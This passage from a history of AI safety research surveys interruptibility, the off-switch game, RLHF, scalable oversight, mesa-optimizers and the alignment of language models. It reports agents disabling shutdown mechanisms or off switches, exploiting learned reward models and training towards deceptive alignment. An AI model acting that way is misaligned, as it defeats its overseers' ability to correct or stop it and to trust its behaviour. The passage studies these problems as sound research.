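- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ · *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action it actually takes next

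Here γ sets how much later rewards count. In the warehouse, suppose γ is 1 and the robot makes each choice once. Going outside gives an immediate reward of 0. The best next action is to fetch a box for a reward of 1, but half the time a person forces the robot to shut down, which gives 0. Q-learning calculates the value of going outside from the best available next action, so the value is 1 and the robot goes outside instead of sorting. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the forced shutdowns, so the value is 0.5 and the robot stays inside.

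Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and reported that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their proof assumes a world with a finite number of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. To allow this exploration, interruptions cannot always succeed early in training, although their chance of success can rise towards certainty. No physical robot can explore forever, so the theorem describes what the agent learns in the limit, not how a robot behaves after a limited amount of training.

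The grid experiments supported the distinction between Q-learning and algorithms like Sarsa, which learn about their own actual behaviour. In one grid, the agent crossed a corridor where it had a 50 percent chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode, unless it took a detour to disable the mechanism. A2C, which is like Sarsa in this respect, disabled it. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, did not, though Leike and colleagues first had to change its code slightly so that it learned from the action imposed on it rather than the one it had proposed.

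The same feature of Q-learning caused a failure in another grid. An agent could drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but afterwards 90 percent of its moves were random. Q-learning values each move as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so Rainbow drank the whisky. When the researchers gave Rainbow the Sarsa rule, it learned to avoid the whisky. Because the same rule makes Q-learning ignore both interruptions and the effect of its own later random moves, neither algorithm was safer in both grids. Policy-gradient methods, which developers later used to train language models, are similar to Sarsa and also need some modification before they are safely interruptible.

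### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to be indifferent to interruption. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would have an incentive to let people switch it off. The robot in their game is designed to maximise a person's utility but is unsure how much utility *u* a proposed action will bring. It can act without permission, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

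If the person knows *u* and always chooses well, she allows the action when *u* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(*u*, 0)]. Without her, the robot does best by acting if E[*u*] is positive and switching off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*u*], 0). Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, its average is never less than E[*u*] or 0. Deferring is therefore always at least as good, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

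If the robot assigns an 80 percent chance to *u* = 10 and a 20 percent chance to *u* = −20, acting alone is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the person decides, the robot gets 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. That averages 8, so the robot gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

The result depends on the assumptions that the robot is really trying to maximise the person's utility, that the person can judge the action, and that deferring has no downside. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the situation as a game in which chance sets *u* and only the human learns its value. If the human switched the robot off at random, her choice would give it no information about *u*, and it would gain nothing by waiting for her.

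People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not show the child an off switch. They modelled a person who errs less often when more is at stake. In a simpler model, the person chooses wrongly with probability *p* whatever the stakes. Deferring in the example above is then worth 8(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 8 − 12*p*, which is better than acting alone only if *p* is less than one third.

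If the robot learns more and becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. Deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*p*, so the robot should defer only if the person errs less than about 2 percent of the time. The more confident the robot becomes, the less often the person can err before the robot stops deferring. If it is confident for bad reasons, people will be unable to switch it off when they need to.

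*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot estimates the person's utilities from her stated preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it. The paper therefore advises against building AI systems on machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

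The off-switch game improved on the earlier shutdown-button result, in which designers could at best make an agent indifferent to being shut down. But it did not show how to train a network to have the right goal and an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. An agent such as DQN treats its reward as given.

### Later criticism

By 2022 language models had overtaken game-playing agents as the expected route to general AI. That year Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that the safety community had put far too much of its effort into RL, which left too few people working on the rest of deep learning. But the two areas overlapped, since RL agents such as DQN were themselves deep neural networks. Safety researchers working on RL also developed methods for learning rewards from human comparisons, which companies later used on language models. The criticism applies more to the work on exploration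 methods and on penalties for side effects such as breaking a vase, which had less connection with systems trained on text. Leike's case for planning around deep RL was reasonable given what researchers knew in 2016, but it didn't justify most of a small field making the same plan.

Alex Turner, who had worked on side effects himself, made a deeper objection. He argued that researchers had misunderstood what reward does in training. In a basic policy-gradient method, after an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, training changes its weights by

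α · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the network gave to that action, ∇ is the direction in the weights that would raise this probability fastest, α is a small constant and *r* is the reward. A reward of 2 pushes the network twice as far as a reward of 1. The reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network produced the action, and the network need not contain any desire for reward. Turner thought that Bostrom and many others had wrongly assumed that an agent trained on reward would try to maximise it.

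Defenders of the older view replied that Bostrom had described algorithms that gradually learn to estimate future reward, as the most impressive systems of the period did. DQN chooses the move with the highest estimate, and AlphaGo searches for moves that lead to good positions. Others said that RL researchers knew the formula well, and that some had studied ideal agents because these were easier to reason about. Turner answered that researchers can be able to derive a formula without using it in their thinking.

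Turner's point is right about what the formula implies, but its consequences differ from problem to problem. The CoastRunners boat didn't need a concept of reward to behave as it did, because training strengthened whatever turns kept it in the lagoon. Turner's point is a much stronger objection to Ring and Orseau's conclusion that an agent would use a delusion box, though an agent that has a good model of the world and plans for high estimated reward might still use one. Turner still worried about future systems, specifically that people would use additional software to turn AI models into agents and then assign them large projects.

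In 2018 Turner proposed a "whitelist" that would allow an agent only certain kinds of change to the objects around it, but he doubted that the method would work for much more capable systems. Abram Demski replied that methods of this type might help with cleaning robots built with slightly improved RL, but could stop working at some point between that level of capability and superintelligence. He feared that a large literature of such methods could make matters worse, because people might trust the methods for systems where they fail.

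This might happen with the similarity score in the reachability method. A clumsy robot can satisfy the score only by keeping the vase intact, but a very capable one might break a family heirloom and make a replica that scores the same as the original.

Leike and colleagues had already warned that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists, so they had not made the claim Demski feared people would infer. Matthew Barnett later argued differently that any method good enough to make a household robot fully reliable would probably keep working for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. But he meant a robot that follows moral rules and accepts shutdown in many environments, and the vase penalties of the 2010s addressed only a small part of that.

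## Scaled-up machine learning without new ideas, 2016 to 2020

The work on vases and off switches assumed an agent that learns by trial and error. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued for a broader assumption, that people might build general AI by giving known learning methods more data and computing power, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such a system prosaic AI and wanted safety researchers to make it their main subject.

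### The case for prosaic AI

Christiano put the chance of prosaic general AI at more than 10 percent, mainly because learning algorithms with plenty of data had for thirty years done surprisingly well against methods that required someone to understand how to think. He thought the chance was higher if general AI came soon. He also thought safety work mattered most in that case, because such work has diminishing returns. He guessed that an hour of it would be about ten times more valuable if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

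Some researchers thought nobody could do useful safety work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Christiano replied that if prosaic AI was plausible, they might already know what it would look like. He also put a limit on what they could gain by waiting. If there are several possible designs, each needing a completely different safety method, and the most likely design has a 40 percent chance, then work on that design alone has a 40 percent chance of being useful. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make researchers at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive on average.

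The limit is correct as an average, but in the other 60 percent of cases these researchers' work would have produced nothing useful. The limit also depends on the 40 percent being a sound estimate, and supporters of seed AI or brain emulation could have made the same calculation while confident in the wrong design.

Others, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AI was probably impossible to align and that people first needed to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano answered that it is hard to show a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every method anyone might try. If prosaic AI was impossible to align, he wanted strong evidence of it, since developers would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

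AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records another reason for his optimism. Many algorithmic problems are either solvable within a century or provably impossible, so he was inclined to think that safety problems would be fairly easy. This comparison is weak because nobody has yet stated the safety problem precisely. Christiano also had a different standard for success from MIRI, which, as he saw it, wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence. He wanted people to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them.

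Christiano expected developers to train AI systems with reinforcement learning (RL), because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. He imagined an RL system that runs a company for profit. It might make cheaper goods, but also influence governments, extort rivals and manipulate people. The company's shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled the system's hardware and reward signal. Developers could train a system to raise a number that was easy to calculate, but they had no method for making it act on people's actual wishes.

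Confidence that deep learning would simply scale up was slow to spread. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that around 2018 Dario Amodei wrote a long document, which was never released, arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that general AI might be about six years away, and Ngo remembers that almost nobody there except Shane Legg was sympathetic. The idea eventually won over much of the field. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes prosaic alignment as the most popular paradigm in alignment research.

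### Assumptions in a general agenda

Christiano hoped to find methods that would work whatever network design or training procedure developers chose. In MIRI's machine learning agenda of the same year, Taylor et al. (2016) similarly wanted solutions that would still work for much more capable systems, and they rejected any that relied on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy.

Even an agenda this general assumes that developers train a system on some objective and that people can supply the necessary judgements. A computer scientist who attended an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety questioned such assumptions with a comparison to the horses of 1890s New York. The city had over a hundred thousand of them, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove manure. Cars then made that problem irrelevant and created others that the planner could not have foreseen.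 Similarly, the problem of specifying rewards for ever larger tasks matters only if AI systems continue to learn from rewards.

Christiano responded to this kind of worry by arguing that any general AI would probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AI, and so would share some of its problems. His prediction that AI would be trained by gradient descent has held up well so far, but he was less accurate about how much of the training would be RL.

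### A reward learned from comparisons

Christiano wanted a way to train systems on human wishes, and in 2017 he helped to develop one. In many tasks people know good behaviour when they see it but can neither demonstrate it nor write a reward function for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network to supply the reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

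1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the second network predicts.
2. Software selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them.
3. The second network, called the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.

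The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If *R₁* and *R₂* are the totals for two clips, the model's probability that the person will prefer clip 1 is

*P* = e^(*R₁*) / (e^(*R₁*) + e^(*R₂*))

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model gives clip 1 a 73 percent chance of being picked. The model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these errors, so an unlikely choice changes it more than a likely one.

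People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. They also trained several reward models, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing questions this way worsened performance on some tasks.

In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright. It needed 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800.

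The researchers also tried the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed similarly to agents trained by RL on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so the comparisons between games are rough.

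The method was also cheap. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, and 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

But the agent could exploit a reward model that stopped learning. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. Leike described another case to the Future of Life Institute, from the game Hero, where players earn points by shooting spiders. The reward model gave credit for shots that seemed about to hit, so an agent learned to fire next to a spider and then turn so that the shot missed. A person who keeps watching can mark such behaviour down if she notices it.

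This method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies later used it to train language models. It also changed how some researchers thought about the older safety problems. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, hoped that a good enough reward model would deal with agents that cause side effects, interfere with their off switches or behave differently when unsupervised. If people could train the reward model to give all these behaviors low reward, designers would not need a separate penalty for each. The paper also suggested that this training might take much less feedback if an agent had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation from a broad range of tasks.

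### Work that people cannot judge

In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three methods of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help a person judge or produce work that she could not manage alone. The methods are meant for tasks that are harder to judge than whether a robot has landed on its feet. For example, few people can tell whether a plan for a city's transit system is good, and its results may take ten years to appear.

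Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). For example, a person comparing two transit plans divides the question into smaller ones about cost, capacity and risk. Copies of an AI system answer these, and she combines their answers. The system then learns to predict her combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. At first the system answers at random, so it can learn only from the simple questions that she answers without help. If the process works, the final system approximates what an enormous team of copies of her would conclude.

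Iterated amplification assumes that a person with several copies of the system can do at least slightly better than one copy alone. The paper's experiments do not test this assumption, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place in five toy problems. In one problem, the system had to follow a chain of up to 63 links between numbers. A question about 16 links could be divided into two questions about 8 links, with the second starting where the first ended. The system learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it would have from correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem rather than tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments show that the training process can be stable and efficient when good ways to divide the problem exist.

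In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Asked where to go on holiday, one might recommend Alaska and the other Bali. The first might then point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. Training rewards only the winner, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

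Debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of her numbers is wrong, and her opponent picks a half she got wrong. After about ten such steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any question in the class PSPACE, which includes problems that would take the judge an exponentially long time to work through alone.

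Whether debate works with human judges depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's only experiment, the judge was a neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels in turn. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas people who argue in words can make things up.

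The prime number example also depends on an opponent who knows which half is wrong. In December 2020 Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that the honest one knows the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. A related weakness, identified by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, is that the original theory allowed the honest side an exponential number of computation steps. They designed new rules under which it needs far fewer, even when its opponent isn't limited to so few. Research on debate continues, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

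In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which extends the method behind the backflip. Developers train one agent on tasks that people can judge without help. That agent then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, which can in turn help them judge the next. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, developers can first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. People then use these reports to reward the novel-writing agent, instead of reading every draft.

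Recursive reward modeling assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately and that judging results is usually easier than producing them. Leike and colleagues admitted that judging is not easier for a yes-or-no question unless the answer comes with an explanation. The AI assistants that help people judge the results also have to cover everything that matters. If an agent writes a novel and nobody checks whether it is original, the agent is not rewarded for originality.

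All three proposals build a judgement that people can trust from smaller pieces, and errors may grow as the pieces are combined. Suppose each answer from an assistant is right 99 percent of the time, and a conclusion needs ten right answers. If the errors are independent, the conclusion will be correct about 90 percent of the time. If each of the ten answers in turn depends on ten others, the figure falls to about 37 percent. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could learn to catch one another's mistakes, but they left open whether errors would accumulate.

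Yudkowsky's deeper objection to amplification was that Christiano reasoned as if training for a behaviour produced exactly that behaviour, when it would produce behaviour that mostly matched but deviated in strange ways. A large system made of such parts might behave in ways that nobody could predict by examining one part. Christiano's supporters could answer that each system learns from a slightly weaker one that people have already made safe. But then every step has to preserve safety, including any safety that depends on how the copies work together. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in these interactions. The 2018 experiments could not settle this disagreement, because they used hand-written algorithms that combined the pieces correctly.

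### Goals that training did not intend

Even a perfect training signal might not give a network the intended goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if training produces a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it is one level below the training process. Its goal is whatever did well in training, rather than one chosen by a programmer.

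"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) separated two problems. Outer alignment means training the system on an objective that matches what its designers want. Inner alignment means making the system's own goal match that objective. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes and rewarded whenever it reaches a door, and all the doors in training are red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, since both goals earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would go skilfully to the furniture.

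In the gridworld experiments, agents with a correct reward failed clumsily, for instance by running into lava. The agent in the maze also has a correct reward, but it moves skillfully toward the wrong goal. A very capable system that pursues the wrong goal could do much more harm than a clumsy one.

Hubinger and colleagues expected the problem mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They argued that varied tasks would make learned search more useful, and used a simple model to explain why. Training has a total amount *P* of optimisation to spend, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. It can divide this among *N* different tasks as ready-made habits. It can also spend *f*(*x*) of it on building a network that does *x* bits of search for itself on every task. The best choice of *x* maximises

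(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and building a network that does 10 bits of search uses 200 of them. With ten tasks, a network that relies only on habits gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits per task, and the searching network gets 800/10 + 10 = 90. With a hundred tasks, the first gets 10 and the searching network gets 18. A network that plays one simple game can rely on habits, but general AI would have to handle far more situations than anyone could prepare it for.

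The size of the network matters too, because a larger one can represent more kinds of algorithm, including search. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and a general search procedure can be simpler than a long list of specific rules. Hubinger and colleagues added that a system that learns to predict people may have to model how they pursue goals, and might then use the same mechanism to pursue goals itself. For these reasons, researchers who expected general AI to be a large network trained on varied data had more cause to worry about inner misalignment than those who expected to write an AI's goal directly.

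The worst case they described was deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and satisfies it only to pursue a different goal later. Better human judgement of its answers would not reveal this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore added a safeguard to amplification, in which the person and her AI assistants also inspect the system whenever training changes it.

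The argument was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had precisely defined an optimizer or could easily look for one inside a network. A later experiment by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues produced behaviour much like that of the agent in the maze. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end.

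CoinRun is good evidence that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation and use them for something its designers did not intend, even though the reward was correct. It is weaker evidence about mesa-optimizers, since a network with a simple habit of running right would behave the same way without searching for anything. The researchers had arranged the levels so that nothing in training distinguished the coin from the end of the level. When they put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common. This fix works when developers know which two goals the agent might confuse, but with a general system they may not know.

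### Services instead of an agent

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce the risk by training many systems on narrow tasks. They took this idea from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general AI need not arrive as a single agent. Companies already developed AI by making separate products for separate tasks, and he expected them to automate more and more of that development. The result would be a large collection of services that could together do anything a general agent could, including the design of new services.

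A service in this sense has a limited task, limited resources and a point at which it finishes. For example, a system can design bridges better than any engineer without having plans of its own for the world. Another service can check the design, and people decide whether to build the bridge. Drexler claimed that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI without agents that have long-term goals, but he did not claim that such agents were impossible to build.

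If he was right, some of the problems MIRI and DeepMind had worked on were less urgent. A translation service, for example, is unlikely to resist being switched off or to protect its goal from revision. Misuse would matter more, because anyone with access to the services could combine them for harmful purposes. Possible disruption from very fast technical progress would also matter more.

In 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to doubt that AI systems would remain tools that only give advice. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that companies have a commercial reason to let AI act by itself, because in areas such as trading or driving it will be faster and cheaper than a system that has to wait for a person to act on its advice. The essay also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect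 and which calculations to run will learn more from the same resources.

Leike made a similar prediction in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that people "will just want to build agents". Even looking something up and writing an email about it takes a series of decisions. Separate services could do this too, but something has to choose which service to use next, and whatever makes that choice over a long task behaves much like an agent.

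Gwern's commercial argument has held up better than his argument about learning, as companies now sell language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. His argument about learning looked weaker at first because the language models that appeared around 2020 gained most of their abilities from a fixed collection of text and did not select any of what they were trained on.

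## Language models, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story for several paragraphs while staying on topic. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages. Safety researchers had little theory about what such a system might become, because most of them expected general AI to be an agent that acts and collects rewards. By 2023, many of them expected general AI to develop from a language model.

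### How the expectation spread

Before GPT-2, researchers mostly valued language models as components of other products. A 2016 paper from Google Brain, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, justified work on better models by citing their use in speech recognition and translation. It did not discuss what a model would have to learn to predict text extremely well.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, seems to have expected more from scale early on, but the evidence is his own memory and Ngo's. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei dated his unpublished memo on the "big blob of compute" to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, which fits Ngo's recollection better. Amodei added that the memo was not specifically about language models. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic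 with him were among the first to recognise the effects of scale, in 2019 and 2020. He has an interest in that account because he runs Anthropic, though papers from the time partly support it.

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson". In 70 years of AI research, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building researchers' knowledge of the subject into programs helped for a while, but those programs then lost to general methods of search and learning that used more computing power. Many readers took the essay as a reason to expect that simple methods would keep improving with scale, though it didn't predict the success of language models, and Sutton later criticised such models for learning from people's words instead of their own experience.

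Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on this expectation. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and measured their loss on new text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, and a token is a word or part of a word. As long as the models had enough data and training time, the loss followed a power law:

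*L*(*N*) = (*N*꜀ / *N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *N*꜀ is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. A model twice as large would have a loss of 2.85 and give the correct token about 5.8 percent. To halve the loss through size alone, developers would need about 9,000 times as many parameters.

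The improvements were small but predictable, and the network's design had little effect on them. A network with six wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A company could therefore forecast what it would gain by spending more on a method it already had, which was close to what Christiano had meant by prosaic AI. But the law predicts only the loss, so nobody could use it to calculate when a model would be able to write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually. Their advice to use most of any extra computing power for larger models lasted only until 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model.

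GPT-3 tested the expectation in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do tasks such as translation after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, were surprised that the returns had not diminished. His explanation was that a model first reduces its loss by learning spelling and grammar. Most of its remaining errors then occur where the next word depends on a fact or a piece of reasoning, as in the last line of a calculation, so it can improve only by learning those too.

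Some researchers doubted that learning from text alone was enough. Ngo recalls that people at DeepMind expected general AI to need a real or simulated body, and their publications give this some support. In 2021, a year after GPT-3, David Silver, Sutton and two DeepMind colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that an agent could acquire every ability associated with intelligence, including language, by maximising reward in a rich environment. Outside DeepMind, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) had argued against learning from text alone with a story about an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk, but when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it doesn't know what to reply because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

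Later language models easily answer questions like the islander's, so the story was a poor guide to what a text predictor could say. Developers did not need to settle the separate question of whether such a model understands the word "bear" in Bender and Koller's sense. DeepMind itself announced a language model with 280 billion parameters in December 2021.

### Honesty, harm and instructions

DeepMind's safety researchers had already begun to reconsider which problems to work on. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) pointed out that earlier work had mostly assumed a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. Their examples were the office-cleaning robot and the gridworlds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had concentrated on machines with direct control over the world partly because speech and recommendation systems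 seemed to have less potential for harm. Kenton and colleagues thought this underestimated the harm that systems could do by producing text alone.

Kenton and colleagues had several reasons to study "language agents", systems that act only through text, first. These systems were improving quickly, and companies can release software faster than robots. They also expected a text-only system to be easier to control, and thought it might be able to explain itself in ordinary language, provided training gave it an incentive to do so truthfully. They acknowledged that the line between language agents and other systems was blurry, since someone could connect a language agent's output to other machines. Developers have since done much the same by letting language models run commands on computers.

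The change of subject required new definitions. Nobody had needed to say when a boat in a video game was lying. Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition from research on animal signals, under which an agent deceives a person if all of the following hold:

- The person receives a signal *Y* from the agent, or notices that a signal is missing.
- The person responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if *Y* meant that *X* was true.
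- *X* is not true.

"Benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower loss, so the definition does not require proof that the agent intended to deceive. Suppose developers reward a model when users approve of its answers. If it tells a programmer that her faulty code is correct and she rates the answer highly, it has deceived her. If it gets the date of a battle wrong and gains nothing by it, it has made an error. The distinction is useful because developers can try to remove the benefit from deception, though this would not eliminate every mistake. Kenton and colleagues accepted that the definition also covers white lies.

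Manipulation was hard to define. "Alignment of Language Agents" counted an agent as manipulative if it benefits from bypassing a person's reasoning, from the person acquiring a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or from imposing a cost for refusing. This would include some harmless entertainment, such as a story that plays on the reader's feelings. The paper's main concern was that an agent might manipulate people into giving it better feedback or letting it do more than produce text.

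Kenton and colleagues traced such behaviour to mistakes in what designers specify, as earlier researchers had done for reward functions. A language model trained on web pages also learns the prejudices and factual errors in them, even if its designers never wrote a faulty reward. Once models publish text online, later models may train on it and become more confident in the same errors. Debate between AI systems might help people detect lies, but it also rewards being convincing, and people sometimes find a simple lie more convincing than a complicated truth.

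In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that language models should be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. They accepted that these aims could conflict, for instance when a user asks how to build a bomb. They also thought honesty was the most objective of the three, so developers might be able to train some parts of it without human judgements.

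Their simplest method required no training. They wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant behaved well and placed them before the user's question. The model then continued the text as that assistant probably would. This improved the models' choices on about 200 test comparisons, and it helped larger models more. They could also train a model to give the same probabilities without the conversations. In other experiments, models that learned from ranked answers usually did much better than models that only imitated good ones.

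"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) reflected a change in how researchers could work. They could now run experiments on honesty without imagining an agent, because the assistant could already answer questions on almost any subject and people could check many of the answers. But good behaviour on ordinary questions took little work to produce, so the result provided less evidence about models whose answers people cannot check.

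*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, described InstructGPT, which turned similar ideas into a product. GPT-3 continued the text it was given. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists appear on the web. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that had taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

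The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. RLHF training for the large model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These results were a strong commercial argument for RLHF, which had begun as safety research.

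The comparison measured how much people liked the answers, and a small model that follows instructions still knows less than a large one. The safety results were more mixed. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when told to be toxic. It also tended to accept false premises, such as when asked why people should eat socks after meditating. Following instructions and avoiding harm were therefore separate goals that could conflict in training.

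Alignment also entered ordinary computer science courses. Wood-Thomas (2022) introduced it to a Princeton class on large language models in the slides *AI Alignment and LLMs*, using Kenton and colleagues' definition, and told students that they had already met it in InstructGPT. The slides are dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained in a similar way to InstructGPT.

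### A predictor and its characters

Kenton and colleagues still called a language model an agent. In September 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous writer at the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in *Simulators* that this was misleading. According to Janus, researchers had thought carefully about what a perfect reward maximiser would do, but had hardly considered what a perfect text predictor would do. The earliest discussion of the second question that Janus could find was a short forum post from 2019.

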